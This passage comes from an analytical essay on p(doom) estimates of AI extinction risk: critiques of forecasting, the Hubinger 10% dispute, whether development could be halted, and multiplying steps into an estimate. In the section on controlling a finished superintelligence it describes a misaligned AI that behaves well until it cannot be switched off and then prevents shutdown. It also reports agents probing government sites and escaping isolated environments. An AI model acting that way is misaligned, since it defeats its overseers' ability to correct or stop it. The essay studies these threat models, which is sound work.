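Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification, especially when the restrictions burden some people more than others. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where that number came from. They also argue that a forecaster can explain this only by pointing to similar past events, using a reliable theory, or showing a record of good judgement.

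Car insurers can estimate risk well from past events because they can examine thousands of similar drivers, a group known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

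Grace, in *How do we make uncertainty usable*, replied to this kind of objection that people in other fields take subjective probabilities of one-off events seriously, such as the probability that a particular company will go bankrupt in a given month. The example shows that a probability doesn't have to be based on a long series of identical events. But a lender can look at other companies that failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no comparable past cases. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, only to basing policy on the probabilities given for AI risk.

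A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how institutions behave, and no tested theory covers either.

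Estimates of the risk therefore rest on judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

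Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record, which might otherwise help settle whom to trust, could reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports any probability below ε = 1% as 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F's average score is better by an amount of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Random variation in the average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), so detecting the difference would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

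Those totals depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores are identical except on the rare events, so most of the random variation cancels out. N then falls to a multiple of 1/ε², or roughly a hundred thousand. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record that long on questions remotely like extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, anyone who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an uncertain forecaster does better to choose a number near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate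 the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A rule about who must justify a policy, even if it is a good one, is not evidence that the risk is small. Someone with no reference class, theory or track record can't be confident in an estimate of 0.01% either. In the comments on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

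Grace's more basic reply was that governments can't avoid guessing. Decisions to speed up a technology or to regulate it both depend on a guess about how its benefits compare with its harms, and people can at least criticize a guess that is stated. The surveys also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, even if the exact numbers are wrong. Grace did not think the forecasts were highly reliable, and saw them mainly as a reason for urgent and more careful study.

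Unreliable probability estimates matter most when someone multiplies them by the severity of the harm. Raising the chance of extinction from 0.01% to 1% increases the expected loss from 800,000 lives to 80 million, and no existing method can show which probability is closer to the truth. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability would justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their objection works against someone who relies on severity alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks the probability is 10% or more, although that person still has to justify the estimate.

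### The dispute over Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger's post contained no such explanation, and critics objected to the omission. Jake Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that giving a number implies both expertise and evidence. Journalists and other non-technical readers who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such a figure without evidence, though he thought it reasonable to warn people and explain how things could go wrong.

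Gold was right that most readers can't tell a considered guess from a measurement. His point about experience is weaker. He noted that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has a decade of work experience, but much older researchers have given similar or higher figures. One of them is Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimates have changed over the years. If nobody has the relevant expertise, then senior researchers lack it too, and so do people who call the risk negligible.

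Gold was building on a post by Bryan Cantrill, another software engineer, who had called it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. The summary of Cantrill's earlier talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), describes "doomerism" as the idea that AI is "inevitably fated" to present an existential risk. Hubinger's 10% doesn't fit that description, but the complaint about fear doesn't depend on whether his view counts as doomerism. Whether a frightening statement is irresponsible depends largely on whether it is true, or at least well supported, which is disputed here.

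Newport objected more to the danger behind Hubinger's number than to the use of a number. He argued that Hubinger could not mean AI in general and was probably referring to agents that run unsupervised for days, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Newport doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent by themselves. In a related post, *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". This is a real argument for a lower probability. But Hubinger said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, not present models, so the two disagree mainly about what today's systems will lead to.

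Nathan Lambert took a position between the two sides in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*. He credited Hubinger with naming a clear event, when many people use "existential risk" to mean quite different things. He also thought that disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure were likely enough to be worth debating. He called it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but then put the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", which is also an estimate and is open to the same objections as Hubinger's.

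Some replies addressed motives. Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. But even sincere researchers can misjudge the size of a risk. A commenter on Lambert's essay offered evidence, arguing that the Hugging Face attack had shown a substantial risk of losing control even without self-improving AI. The attack is a good reason to raise one's estimate of that risk, but it isn't enough to determine whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

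Axios suggested, more charitably, that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, it is poor shorthand, because someone that uncertain could equally well have said 2% or 40%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, conveyed the uncertainty better in 2011. When asked for the probability that badly done AI would cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

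Dropping the number, as Gold recommended, also has drawbacks. A reader told only that AI "could kill all humans" might imagine a risk higher than 10%, as the experiments on "can" suggest, and could not tell Hubinger's view from Yampolskiy's. A range with a stated basis would be more informative than the word or the figure alone. Hubinger could have given an upper bound as well as a lower one, and said which assumptions most affect his estimate.

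## The claim that humanity could not stop it

"We can't stop it" has at least three meanings. The speaker may mean that nobody is able to halt the building of dangerous AI, or that people could not shut down or overrule a superintelligence once it existed. The speaker may also be complaining that companies and governments could stop it but won't.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, but that governments could prevent anyone from building one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that comes close to the opposite view. Its supporters tend to treat winning the race to superintelligence as a necessity, and they assume that the winner will keep control of what it builds. A treaty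 that prevented anyone from building superintelligence for decades would refute the claim that its construction can't be stopped, but would not be evidence about whether anyone could control it.

Jon Bateman introduced Soares on a Carnegie Endowment podcast as believing that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless countries quickly agree to freeze most advanced research. Without the "unless" clause, this would mean that nobody could prevent extinction.

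### Whether anyone can halt the building of dangerous AI

The argument that nobody can stop the development of superintelligence has four premises: whoever builds it first will gain enormously; many companies and countries are able to try; those that promise to stop could continue in secret; and no authority is strong enough to hold them to the promise. The conclusion is that someone will build it whatever everyone else does, which leads easily to the view that "if it is coming anyway, better that we build it".

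The argument also assumes that any halt would end too soon to be useful. Nobody can guarantee that a technology will stay unbuilt for ever, but a temporary halt can still be worth having. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough". Even if some country is bound to cheat eventually, the halt may last long enough to be useful.

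Amadori and colleagues explain why the prize might look so large. Once recursive self-improvement began, a country with a small lead would pull further ahead, and some writers think a lead of a few months could be decisive. With AI also designing its weapons, the leading country might be able to disable every rival's defences at little cost. A government that believed this would be very reluctant to stop while a rival carried on. (Amadori and colleagues are describing other people's view. One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

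Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the prize is an illusion, because the winner would die with everyone else. They think that people who expect some country to break a treaty are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A simple calculation shows how much depends on those odds. Let V be the value of winning, L the loss if everyone dies, and p the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone. If every rival has stopped, the expected value of building is:

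(1 − p) × V − p × L

Stopping along with the rivals is worth zero, so building is tempting only if the risk p is less than V / (V + L), where V is how good winning is and L is how bad everyone's death is. A leader who accepts a 5% risk must think everyone's death is less than 19 times as bad as winning is good, and some leaders might. To accept a 95% risk, a leader would have to think winning is more than 19 times as good as everyone's death is bad, and few would.

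The premise about gains therefore depends on how large leaders believe the risk is, whatever the true odds. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that leaders may never share their view. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown. Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true, but countries do not always recognise their interests.

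If rivals have not stopped, everyone still bears the risk, and a company that stops alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each player does better by carrying on even if the others stop. Players who would rather stop together than win are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each will stop if it is confident that the others will. They need reliable information about one another, but they don't need to change what they want.

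The number of rivals depends largely on chips. Developers need vast numbers of advanced processors to train the most capable models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has written that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This concentration may not last, since China is developing its own chip industry, and better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. The claim that nobody can stop it could therefore become true later, even if it is false now.

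Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Scher acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly where inspectors had to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. The largest projects would be difficult to keep secret, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from satellites and intelligence agencies. But a state might sign a treaty and still cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons. It ran an enormous secret programme to develop them, and other governments learned a great deal about it only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A biological laboratory is much easier to hide than a giant data centre, so the comparison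 applies better to small research projects than to the largest training runs.

People often cite human cloning as an example of successful restraint. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, although the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. The example refutes the idea that people always build whatever they can. It is weaker evidence that humanity could stop AI, because a cloned baby would bring its makers no great profit or military advantage.

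Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since the countries that have them value them highly. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Yudkowsky and Soares count this limited spread as a success and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. They would accept military force against a country determined to build superintelligence, but would prefer that clear warnings made it unnecessary. Soares told The Spectator much the same.

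But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons, so nobody could safely do to either of them what the United States did to Iran. Both are also among the leaders in AI, so a ban would need their consent. Together they could put great pressure on everyone else.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatories. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They added that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

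The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some were against stopping, while one, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. They agreed that nobody could then slow all frontier AI development, but that people could acquire the means to. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

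Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The letter had famous signatories, but support was incomplete. Signatories made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a count that Mowshowitz quoted, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. If one leading company stayed out of an agreement, the others would still have a reason to fear being overtaken.

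OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for an agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research.

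In a later, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon reported during the pause that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's two pauses, both made at some expense, count against the claim that a company in a race can't stop unless its rivals do. They are good evidence that companies can stop briefly after a specific failure, but weak evidence about a long halt. The September pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI always intended to resume, so it did not test whether a company could hold back for a year while others kept going. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since described the pause as a competitive setback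 and has proposed common rules so that a developer that holds back does not lose ground.

Governments can also impose delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These measures limited access to finished models. To stop companies from training new ones, a government would need to know much more about what happens inside those companies.

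### Whether people could control a finished superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most sweeping case that people could not control a superintelligence. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has shown that people can control a much more intelligent system, and that the burden of proof is on those who want to build one. He says people can't predict everything such a system will do, because they would have to be as intelligent as it is, and can't fully understand or check how it reaches its decisions. He adds that their control would have to last as long as the system existed.

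That last requirement is very hard to meet. If people had a 1% chance of losing control each year, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. However, this assumes that the risk stays constant. If the risk were 5% in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the chance of never losing control would be about 90%. The argument therefore depends on whether people would learn to control such systems faster than the systems became harder to control. Yampolskiy expects that they would not, but the need for lasting control doesn't prove him right.

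Axios reported his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 99.99%, while Field reported it as 99%, which leaves a hundred times as much chance of avoiding one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects a remark by Geoffrey Hinton that put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, and calls that degree of confidence "insane".

Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower argument, since they think people might learn to control a superintelligence given enough time. They argue that nobody is close to knowing how, and that nobody could try again after a serious failure. If a system had unintended aims and could plan better than people, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer switch it off. An off-switch is useful only if people realise they need it, agree to use it, and still control whatever keeps the system running, and a superintelligence might prevent any of these.

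Soares applied this argument to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which lists security measures among the things that society may need time to develop. Mowshowitz quoted him on the "utter futility" of such measures once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. Soares objected that the letter's wording makes the problem sound as if ordinary techniques could solve it. His claim is about systems far beyond present ones, so it doesn't imply that security measures are useless today.

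Many people who work on AI expect it to remain a controllable tool and see its behaviour as an ordinary engineering problem. Field's survey shows that even sceptics do not all hold the strong version of this view. Only 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71, and the few safety researchers 1.29. The word "always" probably lowered these scores, since anyone who could think of one exception had a reason to disagree.

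Respondents' views about control were related to their views about whether to build AGI. Those who thought people should develop AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the question about turning AI off, and those who thought people should never build it averaged 1.8. Beliefs about control may shape whether people want AGI built, or people who want AGI may find it easier to believe that they can turn it off. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

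Supporters of the dominance doctrine can accept that a superintelligence would be an immensely powerful agent rather than an ordinary tool, as long as its operators have the technical means to direct it. Amadori and colleagues identify this ability to control it as the main point on which the doctrine differs from the view that superintelligence will cause extinction. Both sides expect rapid progress and enormous capabilities, so they disagree mainly about whether methods of control will be ready in time. If those methods are not ready, both sides could agree that building superintelligence would be a mistake.

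People can stop present systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It also began requiring staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But these measures depend on someone noticing a problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolated computing environments alone had failed to contain highly capable models.

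OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Safeguards could then improve as fast as the systems they protect against, which would weaken Yampolskiy's argument. But people would also be relying on some AI systems to detect misbehavior in others, and they might get no warning if both kinds of system had the same faults.

Some critics accept the claim about control but reject what Yudkowsky and Soares infer from it. A reviewer in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*) grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but thinks their book does too little to defend its later assumptions. One such assumption is that any plan worth carrying out to stop superintelligence is worth carrying out now. Someone can consistently think that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable and that the world has decades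 to prepare for it.

### When people could stop but won't

A refusal to stop can look like an inability to stop. In September 2026, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate safety efforts. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. He objected to slowing American companies down, but did not argue that the government lacked the power to do so.

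Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian members of parliament that the world should build an "off-switch", by which he meant the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict the development of advanced AI (testimony on openparliament.ca). He separated ability from will, saying that governments did not have those means yet and certainly did not have the political will to use them. Listeners could easily misunderstand the term, since many people would expect an off-switch to turn off an AI system. Bourgon meant the ability to stop such systems from being built, which is useful only before a dangerous one exists.

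The word "we" causes similar confusion. An employee who says "we can't stop" may mean the company, which fears losing to its rivals, while listeners think of humanity as a whole. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was more precise in a statement supporting the July letter, writing that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must therefore coordinate to survive. "Willing" accurately describes a company that could stop but has decided it would lose too much by doing so.

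In a 2022 post that Lawfare quoted, Yudkowsky combined a prediction about people's choices with a claim about what is possible. He wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". If people fail because they hardly try, survival may have been attainable. He and Soares have since written that they don't think stopping the race is unrealistic if world leaders understand the danger. A person can consistently believe that a halt is possible but unlikely, but calling survival "unattainable" suggests that it is impossible.

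Campaigners for a ban usually assume that people can stop AI development. The open letter against superintelligence that AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2025, with more than 50,000 signatories, would be pointless otherwise. People who say that humanity lacks the will to stop are also making a prediction, which new evidence can change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had estimated the probabilities of several ways society might respond to advanced AI. After the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, he became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. The letter was evidence that more people were willing to support a slowdown, although it did not make any AI system easier to control.

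### How one p(doom) figure can hide two opposite beliefs

A single p(doom) figure combines a speaker's view of what people could achieve with a guess about whether they will try, which is why the online supplement *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to such figures. Let a be the probability that the world makes a serious effort to prevent catastrophe. Let d₁ be the probability of catastrophe if it does, and d₀ the probability if it doesn't. Then:

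p(doom) = a × d₁ + (1 − a) × d₀

Suppose two people both put the probability of doom without a serious effort to prevent it (d₀) at 90%. One thinks the world is as likely as not to make that effort (a = 50%) but that it would do little good (d₁ = 70%). The other thinks an effort would almost certainly work (d₁ = 10%) but that people probably won't make one (a = 12.5%). Both have a p(doom) of 80%. If the world were certain to make the effort, the first person's figure would fall to 70% and the second person's to 10%.

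The difference matters because listeners help determine a, the chance of a serious effort. Suppose the second person is right, but most people hear the 80% and conclude that resistance is almost useless. If a then falls from 12.5% to 5%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 80% to 86%. The supplement calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Discouraging people raises the risk only to the extent that prevention is possible, so it would make no difference if d₁ were as high as d₀.

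A high number could equally have the opposite effect. If the same 80% figure frightened governments into action and raised the chance of a serious effort to 50%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 50%. The argument from self-fulfilment therefore depends on how people respond to such numbers. The supplement presents self-fulfilment as a danger but gives no evidence that it has happened.

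Few of the estimates in the supplement specify how society responds. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a p(doom) above 80% and said it had been around 20% two years earlier. The numbers alone don't show whether he had come to think the problem was harder to solve or that people were less likely to solve it. Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%, from the same year, has the same limitation. His later estimates of how society might respond are more informative because they show which part of his forecast depends on what people choose to do.

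## How the claims combine, and when two statements conflict

The three claims are largely independent, so two people with the same p(doom) can hold opposite views about prevention. The one firm link is that calling the risk large implies that the harm is possible. This applies even to someone who calls the risk large because the harm would be severe, since they must still think it has some chance of happening. Saying that the harm is possible doesn't imply that the risk is large, because someone who says that AI could kill everyone may think the chance is one in a billion or nine in ten.

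Even if harm could occur and the risk is large, people might still be able to prevent it. A house with dangerous wiring might be almost certain to burn down, but only because its owner won't pay an electrician for an easy repair. An unlikely harm can also be unpreventable. An asteroid with only a 1% chance of hitting the Earth next month might be impossible to deflect.

The unstoppability claim also doesn't imply by itself that extinction is nearly certain. Superintelligence might be harmless even if nobody could stop it from being built, and people might choose not to build it even if nobody could overrule it once it existed. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, a speaker would have to believe that nobody could stop it at either stage and that it would kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect. A speaker can also be fatalistic while giving a low estimate, for example by putting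 the chance of extinction at 10% and believing that the outcome depends entirely on luck.

People hold several of these combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they accepted that it was possible but thought it very unlikely. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance.

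A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He considers himself an optimist compared with people who have studied the subject, but he thinks the situation is dire and that the world should do much more to prevent a catastrophe. He is claiming that the risk is large, mainly because the harm would be so severe.

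Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted that estimate in a reply. Harms thinks catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but that people can prevent it by not building superintelligence. He summed this up as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty likewise calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods, and proposes that countries agree not to build it. Supporters of the dominance doctrine hold nearly the opposite view.

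Harms also pointed out that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the conditional an easy prediction, but they don't think it is easy to predict whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. A reader who drops the "if" mistakes a warning about one course of action for an unconditional prediction. A review in Lawfare calls the conditional itself unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

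### How one set of beliefs yields several numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years. If that happens, she sees a 60% chance that people will permanently lose control of it. If they do lose control, she sees a 50% chance that everyone will die. She also assumes, for simplicity, that superintelligence can't kill everyone while people still control it. Her beliefs support all of these figures:

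| What she estimates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built within ten years causes extinction | 50% × 60% × 50% | 15% |
| Extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | 60% × 50% | 30% |
| People lose control of superintelligence built within ten years | 50% × 60% | 30% |
| People lose control, if someone builds superintelligence | 60% | 60% |
| Extinction, allowing for a one-in-three chance of a complete halt | 15% × 2/3 | 10% |

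She could tell one interviewer that humanity will probably survive and another that people will probably lose control of superintelligence if they build it. A journalist comparing the two remarks might accuse her of changing her story, and might also miss that her two figures of 30% describe different things. If she counts any permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, her p(doom) is 30%, twice her estimate for extinction.

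The last row is correct only if her original 50% assumed there would be no halt. If she had already allowed for the possibility of one, multiplying by two-thirds would count that possibility twice. A complete halt here means one that lasts all ten years.

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about whether a p(doom) should include a possible halt. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that humanity will never build superintelligence, which includes the possibility of a global ban. Harms called it "a bad take" to argue that p(doom) is low because people might stop. The lower number is legitimate as a forecast, because a ban would reduce the risk, but it is a poor guide to whether a ban is necessary. If a government saw the researcher's p(doom) of 10% and decided that no halt was needed, the risk would return to 15%, because the possibility of a halt was what had lowered her estimate.

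Forecasts of AI risk vary with the period and conditions they cover. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08% for the chance that it would do so by 2030 if progress is slow.

### Estimates made by multiplying steps

Several writers have estimated p(doom) by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, as in the example, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises about what would happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

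| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
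| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5%. It rises to about 8% if we assume that such systems become feasible to build, and to 38% if we assume that the first four premises are all true. All three figures follow from the same set of beliefs.

Carlsmith's 5% also includes a judgement about whether people could stop a catastrophe that had already begun. He thought that serious incidents might lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans on some systems, and he noted that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Partly for this reason, he gave only a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. He was less hopeful that countries would cooperate to prevent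 the disaster.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried lower and higher values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number was much too low, so two people can both accept "at least 5%" and still disagree greatly about the size of the risk.

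Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, started from the other end and asked how humanity might survive. They described four ways:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

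Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so p(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure. Two of these failures correspond to the two main meanings of "we can't stop it". If the ban fails, people haven't stopped dangerous AI from being built, and if detection and disabling fail, they can't stop it once it exists. But a high chance that a ban will fail doesn't mean that a ban is impossible. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban would need the whole world to agree even though each country and company would gain from continuing, which is partly a problem of willingness.

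Small disagreements about each way of surviving add up to a large disagreement about doom. If each of the four ways has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets a p(doom) of about 66%, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%.

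Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that scientific obstacles or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To get the risk down to 5%, they must also give at least a 75% chance that good goals or human oversight would save humanity if AI did become that powerful. Carlsmith's first estimate was also 5%, but it only covers the period up to 2070, while theirs covers a few thousand years. The two estimates also cover different events. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI taking political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

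Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used four steps. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a given period. Let p₂ be the probability that it then takes over, so that AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere. Let p₃ be the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change or mistakes come to light. Then:

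p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The first term covers AI that has the wrong goals when it takes over, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four steps, so they chose values for illustration. Three quite different sets of beliefs lead to similar totals:

| Beliefs | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Chance of takeover (p₁ × p₂) |
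|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| AI certainly arrives, but people probably keep control | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| AI certainly arrives and probably takes over, but is probably benign | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 80% |

A person with the third set of beliefs has the lowest p(doom) in the table but is by far the most confident that people will lose control. Growiec and Prettner don't count a takeover by benign AI as doom, since they think it could bring enormous wealth, but they expect any takeover to be irreversible. So if every permanent loss of human control counted as an existential catastrophe, the third person's p(doom) would be 80% instead of 15%.

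### Missing routes and long chains

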